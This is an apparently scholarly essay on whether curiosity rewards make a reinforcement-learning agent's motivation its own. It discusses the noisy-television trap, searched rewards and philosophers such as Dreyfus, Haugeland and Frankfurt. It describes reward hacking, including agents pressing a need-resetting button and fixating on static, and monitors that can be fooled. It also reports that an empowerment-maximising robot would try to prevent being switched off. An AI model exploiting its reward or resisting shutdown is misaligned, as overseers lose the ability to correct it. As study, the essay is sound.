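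In one test, each lifetime consisted of 200 attempts to find an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place throughout. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back there. A count reward and the prediction-error reward of Pathak's team, by contrast, kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal.

The learned curiosity was also selective. In another test, object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, object B was never worth more than 0, and object C was never worth less than 0. The network encouraged agents to try A and C and then stick with the better one, but it discouraged them from trying B. That is sensible in the worlds it trained on, but the same reward would presumably steer agents away from B in a world where B was valuable.

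Language models now write reward functions too, though mostly for particular tasks and not for curiosity. In *EvoNav* (2026), a language model starts with a task description and a simple reward function from the researchers. It proposes reward code for robot navigation and revises it using measurements of how each version performed. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes the reward function from a plain-language description of the environment. After a short training run, automatic checks look for known kinds of failure, and the model can revise the function up to three times.

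### What a search can't select against

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a searched reward would resist an exploit that was absent during the search. The agent has four "needs", which it satisfies by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and operating a door or box. Each need h starts at 0.5, and the agent's total drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄².

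The reward at each step is the fall in V. The search set twelve numbers: the weight of each need, how much an event relieved it and how fast it grew back. It chose them by how well agents learned two tasks involving keys, doors and boxes. With the winning numbers, agents earned reward for the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each attempt, and for new views throughout.

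Metoyer then tested the searched reward on a third task that had not been used in the search. Averaged over training, agents with the searched reward succeeded 46 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for agents with a simple novelty reward and less than 1 per cent for agents with the task reward alone. Agents with an older hand-designed reward, which used knowledge of the task to specify the right key and the right door, succeeded 77 per cent of the time.

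The exploit was a button that set all four needs to zero. Pressing it at the start of an attempt immediately earned the whole initial drive of about 0.64, the most the agent could earn from its needs in one attempt. Three of the needs never grew back, so keys and doors then earned nothing. When Metoyer trained new agents on one of the original tasks with this button available, their average success rate fell from 83 per cent to 14 per cent. Agents with no curiosity reward had succeeded 29 per cent of the time on that task, although in a separate set of runs.

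Late in training, the agents pressed the button on about 8 per cent of steps, less often than if they had chosen actions at random. The button seems to have harmed their performance mainly by removing the reward that would have guided them to the key and the door.

Pressing such a button, unlike watching a television, changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, but the same lesson about selection applies to both. Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that occur in its test environments. The search in the boxes experiment could reject reward functions that led to excessive box-opening because opening boxes without eating was possible there and lowered the score. Natural selection has the same limitation, so it could hardly have favoured people who ignored endless new pictures on a screen before screens existed.

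### In what sense searched rewards are designed

In these projects, the researchers gave up some decisions and kept others:

| Source | What the search decided | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Singh, Lewis and colleagues | The value of each situation, or the weights of eating and novelty | The candidates, the learner, the environments and the measure of fitness |
| Alet and colleagues | The formula | The building blocks, the learner, the room and the score |
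| Zheng and colleagues | The numbers inside a neural network | The type of network, the learner, the tasks and the task reward |
| Metoyer | Twelve numbers | The four needs, the form of the reward, the learner and the training tasks |

Some of these rewards are not designed, if "designed" means that somebody wrote or foresaw the formula. Alet's team had to study one of their results to work out what it did. But all of the rewards are designed if it is enough that researchers set the standard for selecting them. Zheng and colleagues define the task reward, which is their standard, as capturing "the designer's preferences".

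Researchers can also remove the explicit test. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated animals inherit the weights of their reward functions and learn from those rewards during their lives. They use energy when they move, and die if they run out. Reward weights spread or disappear with the animals that carry them, so no program has to score the reward functions. People still chose the animals' senses, how much energy movement uses, and the rules of birth and death. They therefore designed the conditions under which selection happens, which is a weaker form of design than choosing a goal.

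Natural selection lacks even that kind of author, as far as biology is concerned. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as slowly aligning reward functions with fitness, but with no clear point at which they would settle. An evolved reward may therefore be a proxy for what helped an animal's ancestors and a poor guide to what would help the animal now.

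## Whether being exploitable shows that a reward was written from outside

The inference from the noisy television starts with an agent's useless behaviour and ends with the claim that its curiosity belongs to its designer. It has five steps:

1. An agent can maximise a curiosity reward by doing something useless, such as watching static.
2. The reward is therefore a proxy for something else.
3. That something else is the designer's aim, because the agent has no standard by which watching static is a failure.
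4. Someone other than the agent therefore wrote the reward function.
5. The curiosity is therefore not the agent's own motivation.

Step 4 is true of nearly every curiosity reward in use, and step 5 may well be true too, but that doesn't show that the argument supports either of them.

### From useless behaviour to a proxy

Behaviour is useless only relative to some purpose. Watching static earns the trapped agent more reward than anything else it could do, so it is the agent's most useful behaviour when judged by the reward function alone. It is useless only if the reward was supposed to encourage exploration or learning. Anyone who accepts step 1 in this sense has already assumed step 2.

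We can avoid the circle by saying only that the agent's predictions have stopped improving and that it no longer visits new places. Anyone can check this without knowing what the reward was for. But then step 2 doesn't follow. Suppose a program assigns a random number to each square of a grid, and an agent earns that number for every step it spends there. The agent will settle on the square with the highest number and learn nothing more, much like the agent at the television. Yet its reward is not a proxy, because nobody chose the numbers to promote anything else. A person can likewise spend an afternoon watching waves for its own sake.

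A defender of the argument can reply that curiosity rewards aren't random numbers, and that the researchers who proposed them explained their purpose. That is a good reason to accept step 2, but it comes from the researchers' papers, not from the agent's behaviour.

### Whose standard the agent fails

Step 3 seems right about the agents that researchers usually build, though a prediction-error agent's forward model might supply a standard. Training makes the forward model reduce its errors, while the agent's policy learns to go where those errors are large. The model's errors at the television stay high, so perhaps the agent is failing by the model's standard.

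With the eight-channel television, however, the trained model gives each channel a probability of 1/8. This is the best possible forecast, so further training can't improve it. The model's errors affect the policy only through the reward, which trains the policy to seek large errors.

An agent that also earns a task reward misses that reward by watching, because it never reaches the exit. But if watching brings a higher total reward, the agent has no other standard by which maximising that total is a mistake. A person in the maze with fifty random pictures could think that they should have gone straight to the prize.

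We know the ordinary agent can't do this because we can inspect its program, which contains a policy, a model and a reward formula. We couldn't tell from its behaviour alone, because an agent that recognised its mistake but couldn't stop would behave the same way.

Step 3 also moves too quickly from "not the agent's aim" to "the designer's aim". Natural selection is a third possibility.

### From a proxy to an author

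Evolved curiosity, which nobody designed, can also lead animals astray. A lecture handout from the University of Oxford cites Berlyne's observation that animals sometimes attend to novel things even when this is dangerous, and people in the maze experiment kept returning to random pictures. If evolved curiosity is a proxy, then a proxy can exist without a designer, and step 4 doesn't follow from step 2.

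The argument could be repaired by stipulating that only a mind can select a proxy. Evolved curiosity would then not be a proxy, and step 4 would follow. But the television example would no longer establish step 2, because an evolved curiosity could produce the same behaviour without being a proxy in this narrower sense.

Another repair is to count natural selection as an outside author. Step 4 then holds for people too, and step 5 implies that nobody's curiosity, hunger or love for their children is their own. Few people who find the argument persuasive would accept that conclusion.

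The argument has a similar problem with rewards that resist noise. KL-KSA, the ideal agent that Orseau and colleagues defined in 2013, doesn't count noise as information, so it doesn't get stuck watching static. Its objective was still written by people. If getting stuck were evidence that a reward was written from outside, not getting stuck would have to be at least slight evidence that it wasn't. Yet nobody would conclude from KL-KSA's better behaviour that it had chosen its own objective.

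A calculation shows how little the exploit can tell us about authorship. Suppose we find a curious agent of unknown origin, and we think it equally likely that someone wrote its reward and that the reward arose without an author. Suppose also that 95 per cent of written curiosity rewards are exploitable, and 90 per cent of unwritten ones. Once we discover an exploit, the probability of an author is

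0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 0.51.

Discovering that a reward can be exploited is weak evidence that it was written from outside. For illustration, it might raise the probability from 50 to 51 per cent. The change is small because a reward would probably be exploitable whether or not it was written from outside. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that almost every proxy is hackable when all stochastic policies are available, regardless of where the reward came from.

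The answer depends mostly on how often unwritten curiosity goes wrong:

| Share of unwritten rewards that are exploitable | Probability of an author after finding an exploit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 90% |

Someone who thinks that evolved curiosity rarely goes astray will choose the bottom row and find the argument fairly convincing. The maze experiment and Berlyne's animals are reasons to choose a higher row, though neither shows how often evolved curiosity goes astray.

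In practice nobody starts from even odds, because the researchers published their formulas and the code makes authorship plain. A reader of their papers might already put the odds that a person wrote a given reward at 9,999 to 1. Learning of the exploit multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.9, to about 10,550 to 1.

Whether an agent ever stops watching could be more informative than whether its reward can be exploited. An artificial agent may watch television static for as long as it runs, while a person would presumably get hungry, tired or fed up. If half of all written rewards led to endless watching and only one in twenty unwritten ones did, seeing it would raise the odds that a reward was written from even to 10 to 1. But this difference arises because an animal has many competing motives and most experimental agents have one or two. If a designer wrote a dozen competing motives into an agent,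 it would leave the television as readily as an animal would.

### What the failures do reveal

An agent's staying at the television is much better evidence about what it pursues than about who chose that goal. Researchers often describe a curious agent as if it sought to learn about its world, but another hypothesis is that its policy simply favours large prediction errors. Suppose an agent that pursued learning would still be at the television after a long time in 5 per cent of cases, and one that pursued errors would still be there in 90 per cent. Finding the agent there would then favour the second hypothesis by 18 to 1.

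The long time is essential because a learner, like the players in the monster game, can't know in advance what is unlearnable. A brief stay at the television is therefore weak evidence, even if the agent learns nothing there.

Prediction-error rewards also fail in the opposite direction, by giving no reward where a curious person would find plenty to investigate. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* gives the example of the night sky, which is among the most predictable things we see but has occupied scientists for millennia. Another example, which the post credits to Rosa Cao, is a stone that produces an endless, steady stream of blood. After a day or two, an agent could predict the stream perfectly and would earn no reward for watching it, but a scientist would grow more perplexed every day and might spend a lifetime seeking an explanation.

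The post attributes the difference to a desire for explanation, which people have in addition to their interest in surprises. It acknowledges that some other reward function might make an agent search for explanations. Compression progress is a candidate, since a short theory of how the planets move would save space even for an agent that could already predict where they will appear tonight.

The static and the stone make a strong case that prediction error is not curiosity in the everyday sense. But this mismatch in content doesn't show that the reward was written from outside, because even a formula that matched human curiosity exactly, including how people respond to blood-producing stones, would have an author.

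### Dreyfus on rules and needs

The philosophers who deny that machines care about anything have a stronger case for step 5 than the five-step argument does, because their case doesn't depend on any particular failure, such as the noisy-television problem.

In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) writes that in every application of reinforcement learning, the programmer has to use knowledge of the problem to formulate a rule for the immediate reward. The problem itself determines the rule in games and route-finding, but not in ordinary human life. Even if people simply maximised their satisfaction, a program that imitated them would need a rule giving the satisfaction from every possible action in every possible situation. According to Dreyfus, people "do not have or need any such rule", because their needs, desires and emotions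 give them a direct sense of whether what they are doing is appropriate.

This passage is about reinforcement learning in general, so applying it to curiosity rewards is an inference. The complaint applies only partly to them. A curiosity reward requires no knowledge of the particular problem, but somebody still had to write the rule.

It is less clear that this separates agents from people. An artificial agent doesn't consult its reward function, just as people don't consult a rule to find out whether they are satisfied. The agent's learning component receives a number, much as an animal's receives a signal from the critic in its brain. That critic may follow a regularity that a scientist could write down, even though the animal knows nothing about it.

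Dreyfus makes a more ambitious argument in an older chapter of the book. He says that when we feel a need, we don't at first know what we need. We look for whatever relieves our restlessness, and the need becomes definite only once we have found something that does. Following the philosopher Samuel Todes, he calls this a "creative discovery". For example, a man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he didn't need before, and then sees himself as having lacked her all along.

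Dreyfus contrasts needs of this kind with a utility function, the list of objectives and priorities that a programmer gives a machine. The list has to be specific from the start, and the machine has to check its progress against it at set intervals. A human concern becomes only as specific as the situation requires, and it shapes what the person notices at every moment.

The same point applies to curiosity, though the television argument misses it. The formula for a prediction-error reward is complete before the agent takes its first step, and nothing the agent encounters can reveal that it was looking for something else. A bored teenager who picks up a friend's guitar, by contrast, may discover that music was what had been missing. The neural-network rewards of Zheng's team come a little closer to this, since what they reward can change during an agent's lifetime, but training has fixed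 the network's response to every possible history in advance.

Dreyfus concludes that indeterminate needs "cannot be simulated on a digital machine", because such a machine only passes through a series of determinate states. This seems the weakest part of his argument. Elsewhere he accepts that, given enough time and memory, a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the nervous system. He adds, fairly, that this wouldn't vindicate his opponents, who wanted to reproduce thinking with explicit rules about facts. But his concession means that determinate states are not the obstacle. A simulated brain could be in a definite state at each instant without any part of that state specifying what would satisfy its needs.

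The 1992 introduction is also more cautious than the older chapter. It accepts that people could in principle duplicate some of the brain's mechanisms in hardware and get intelligence in restricted domains, but it doubts that anyone will soon build a learner that shares enough human concerns, which depend on a vulnerable body and an upbringing in a culture.

The computer scientist Terry Winograd restates the contrast in *What's up with AI* (2025), a talk at the Topos Institute. He lists ten things that might distinguish people from computers, including consciousness, understanding and desire, then adds an eleventh, care. He quotes B. Rousse and David Spivak, who hold that care is a way of being involved with things before we reflect on our values, not a set of values we could list.

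If that is right, no reward function amounts to care, because every reward function specifies what to value. A curiosity reward with no loopholes would fall short just as much as one that an agent can exploit by watching static.

### Haugeland on giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland objected that computers don't give a damn. Course notes from Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explain this as the lack of a sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish. A blog post, *Do ogregores give a damn?* (2023), quotes Haugeland saying in a documentary that what happens in the world matters to us. The post calls it plausible that AI systems don't yet give a damn, but raises the question of whether only humans can.

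In Haugeland and Pagondiotis's 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland says that scientists take risks with their theories because only some possible observations would fit them. He argues that someone who didn't give a damn about conflicts between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist, since the effort to resolve those conflicts drives research. Sometimes that effort fails for so long that scientists have to face giving up the whole theory, which takes a deeper kind of responsibility.

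Haugeland was not discussing curiosity rewards, but the comparison is close because a prediction error is a conflict between theory and observation. A scientist works to resolve such a conflict, whereas the policy of a prediction-error agent is rewarded for it and loses that reward once the model resolves it. The agent at the television has therefore found the best source of reward in its world, in a situation that would exasperate a scientist.

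Learning-progress rewards fit Haugeland's description better, since the agent earns them by resolving the conflict. That makes the agent behave more like someone who gives a damn, but Haugeland would presumably not accept the behaviour as proof that it does. He says he is "quite confident" that computational machines can't take responsibility for what they value.

Others who follow Haugeland disagree about how far his point reaches. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), an article about language models, argues that understanding requires care and the capacity for responsibility. On that view, a system without them wouldn't understand that static is pointless, however well it avoided it. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) starts from the same philosophers but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It suggests that with enough time, "we might make computers give a damn" by making them more responsive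 to their own limits and to a complex world. If the essay is right, being made by someone doesn't prevent a machine from caring.

### Nothing at stake

The most detailed account of when a goal is an agent's own comes from enactive cognitive science, which explains the mind by starting from how living things keep themselves alive. Froese and Ziemke (2009) apply this account to robots in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They point out that an observer can describe a system as pursuing a goal that isn't its own. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the goal comes from whoever designed and set it.

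Adding a part that represents motivation doesn't help either. One of their examples is a simulated robot with two extra inputs, which its designer calls hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but in their view, saying that the robot wants to drink is only a metaphor. A designed "value system" that rates how well the robot is doing is just a more complicated connection between its sensors and its motors.

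They draw on a 2003 text by the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who argued that a robot's world is "quite devoid of significance" and that a robot cares about what it is doing only in a figurative sense. Di Paolo accepted that purposeful behaviour needs feedback, in which a system's actions change what it senses and its sensations change what it does, but he denied that feedback is enough.

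According to Froese and Ziemke, artificial agents lack something the philosopher Hans Jonas described when he compared an animal with a target-seeking torpedo. A machine like the torpedo exists even when switched off, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself out of food and air, which it may fail to do. Jonas thought that this is why an organism has concerns, the most basic being to continue existing.

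On this view, an agent watching static has nothing at stake. A rat that watched static forever would starve, but the program will run for as long as the computer is on. Even in the video games in Burda's experiments, where the agents learned to avoid dying, dying only reduced the novelty they encountered.

Froese and Ziemke write about robots with built-in values in general, so applying their argument to curiosity rewards is again an inference. It is a small one, because a curiosity reward is a designed signal to the agent of how well it is doing.

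However, the enactive case does not support inferring step 5 from step 4. Froese and Ziemke ask what kind of body would make a robot's goals its own, and they propose two design principles for creating one. The system must produce and maintain its own identity, and it must regulate its behaviour according to what threatens that identity. Designers would set up the conditions under which such a system could form. So even these critics think engineers could bring about a system with goals of its own.

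They also admit in a footnote that their positive claim doesn't follow with logical necessity. The fact that an organism must keep rebuilding itself doesn't prove that it has a perspective from which things matter. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent the theory is.

*Living systems* argues that enactive thinkers can't show that an organism has purposes just by pointing to how it interacts with its surroundings, because the theory they built on treats life like any other natural phenomenon, as something that occurs without goals, purposes or intentions. That older theory, autopoiesis or self-production, describes how a living cell continually makes the parts it consists of. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, and it can go out, but nobody thinks it cares whether it does.

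### Adding costs and boredom

An engineer might answer the critics by making the agent lose energy while it watches the television. Suppose the eight-channel television earns the agent 3 bits per step, nothing else in its world earns anything, and each step at the television uses c units of energy. If c is 2, the agent still gains 1 per step and stays, but if c is 4, it loses 1 per step and leaves. A boredom term that grew with each consecutive step in the same place would have a similar effect.

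The engineer has removed the fixation by changing one number, c, which the engineer also chose. The exploit disappears as c passes 3, but nothing that might bear on ownership changes at that point. It is hard to believe that the motivation belonged to the designer at c = 2 and to the agent at c = 4. This is probably the clearest reason to separate exploitability from ownership.

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, try something more substantial. They take the criticism made by Froese and Ziemke and test an actual measure of intrinsic motivation against it. The measure is empowerment,

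E = max I(S′; A),

where A is the agent's action, S′ is what it senses next, I is the information that one carries about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If four buttons reliably turn on four different lights, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the buttons are disconnected, or if every one of them brings up a random picture, it is zero.

Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment is connected to survival in a way that a battery reading isn't. A robot that has been switched off has no empowerment, even if its battery is full, because it can no longer affect anything it senses. They treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, after which a system can't recover without help. By keeping its empowerment above zero, an agent stays able to maintain it. They note that a robot of this kind would try to stop anyone from switching it off.

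They conclude that empowerment could serve as a truly intrinsic value for an agent whose existence is precarious. But they concede that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious. Either a designer has to specify the danger, or it has to arise from how the agent depends on its surroundings. Most current robots don't depend on their surroundings in this way, since they can stay switched off for a month and then carry on as before.

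Empowerment also provides a check on the five-step argument. Random pictures don't attract an agent that maximises empowerment, but the agent still never inspects the machine in the alarm environment. If someone built a precarious, self-maintaining agent with this motive, its motivation would meet Guckelsberger and Salge's conditions for being the agent's own and would still be exploitable.

### Whether a purpose's origin settles whose it is

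The standard philosophical account explains a biological purpose by its evolutionary history. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts spread by pumping blood in earlier generations. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama reject this history as the basis for an agent's norms. They ground the norms in how the agent maintains itself now, including how its habits of sensing and acting are organised.

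If norms depend on present organisation, whether a motive is the agent's own depends on its part in keeping the agent going, not on whether it began with natural selection, a parent or a programmer. Curiosity helps to sustain a young animal, which would learn little about its surroundings without it. A prediction-error reward doesn't sustain the program that receives it, so the ordinary artificial curious agent still fails the test, though not because of where its reward came from.

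Orseau used another standard in 2011 when he called the knowledge-seeking agent "completely autonomous". He argued that AIXI, the ideal agent from which it derives, can't be fully autonomous because a "teacher" has to define its tasks by supplying rewards. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher because it generates its own evaluation from what it observes.

This makes the agent independent in how it operates, because nobody has to tell it how well it has done once it is running. A thermostat is independent in the same way after someone has set it. But Orseau still chose exploration as the agent's goal and wrote the formula that defines it.

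Knowledge is plausibly a less arbitrary goal than points in a video game, since it helps with almost any other goal. That would explain why many different designers, and natural selection, have all settled on something like curiosity. But the agent still didn't choose this goal, even if everyone would choose it for the agent.

Static could trap Orseau's 2011 agent but not its successor, KL-KSA. Both agents were designed by humans and need no teacher, so removing the flaw did not change their autonomy or authorship.

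### Endorsing or rejecting a desire

A person who has spent two hours scrolling through short videos may wish that she wanted to stop, while a stuck agent has no such wish. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that having desires about which of one's desires should move one to act is central to being a person.

Frankfurt illustrated the idea with drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he does act on it, the craving has overpowered him, and in an important sense the force that moves him is not his own. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for another addict, who has the same craving but has no view about it.

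The test seems to fit the television well. The person who regrets her scrolling resembles the unwilling addict, and the prediction-error agent resembles the wanton, because it has a motive and no attitude towards it. The test also explains why the attitude matters rather than the exploit. Another person might scroll just as long and be entirely happy with it, in which case she would not be acting on a desire that she rejects.

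But Frankfurt counted very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons. A two-year-old who empties a kitchen drawer has no opinion about her own curiosity. If she had to endorse that curiosity for it to be her own, it wouldn't be hers, which seems wrong. Frankfurt's test may identify something special about adults, but it can't show that an artificial agent lacks a motivation that toddlers and rats have.

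An engineer could also try to build an agent that passes the test. In the ten-junction maze with a curiosity weight of b = 0.1, watching the television was worth 1 and walking to the exit about 0.39. Suppose a monitor checks every 1,000 steps whether the agent's prediction errors have fallen, and halves b if they haven't. After one halving, watching is worth 0.5, which is still more than the exit. After two it is worth 0.25, so once the policy has adjusted, the agent leaves and has in a sense rejected its own desire.

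Few people would say this is what Frankfurt meant, because the monitor's standard came from the engineer. The monitor is also exploitable. If the static faded by itself, the errors would fall and the monitor would leave b unchanged, even though the agent had learned nothing. A second monitor could check the first, but each added monitor would have the same problem.

People face a version of this regress. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and asked why it should represent what the person really wants any better than her other desires do. The scroller's wish to stop may come from her parents or from an article about screen time. If that wish can still be her own, then the monitor's outside origin can't be the only thing wrong with it.

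Haugeland considers a similar reply in the 2006 interview. He says people can refuse to follow the rules they are given, but a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He calls it "absurd, and even vile" to reply that a person who refuses out of love, faith or conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. He thinks that telling what we ought to do from what we are told to do means taking responsibility and deciding who we are, which no rule can do for us.

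Many readers will share the reaction, but as an argument it mostly restates the difference it was supposed to establish. It does suggest what the engineer's monitor lacks. The monitor applies one fixed check to one number, while a person who reconsiders her scrolling can weigh it against her friendships, her work and her idea of a good life, and can later decide that the standard she used was wrong. The difference is large, though it might be one of degree.

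Frankfurt's test is harder to apply to language models. A model trained with a bonus for surprising answers could write a competent criticism of such bonuses, but that wouldn't show that the model rejects them, since it might have written a defence just as readily. The test would require at least that the judgement be stable and that it affect what the model does later.

The standards give different verdicts on the same four cases:

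| Case | Can useless or dangerous novelty draw it in? | Does it need a teacher to supply rewards? | Is its existence at stake? | Can it reject its own motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-error agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| KL-KSA | Not if the novelty is only noise | No | No | No |
| Rat | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Adult human | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the column about novelty, and no critic thinks that ignoring static shows that KL-KSA cares about knowledge. The rat has the same entry in that column as the prediction-error agent, yet an enactive critic would say that the rat's curiosity is its own. To distinguish the rat from the agent, that critic would have to look at how each stays in existence, and would not need to consider the television.
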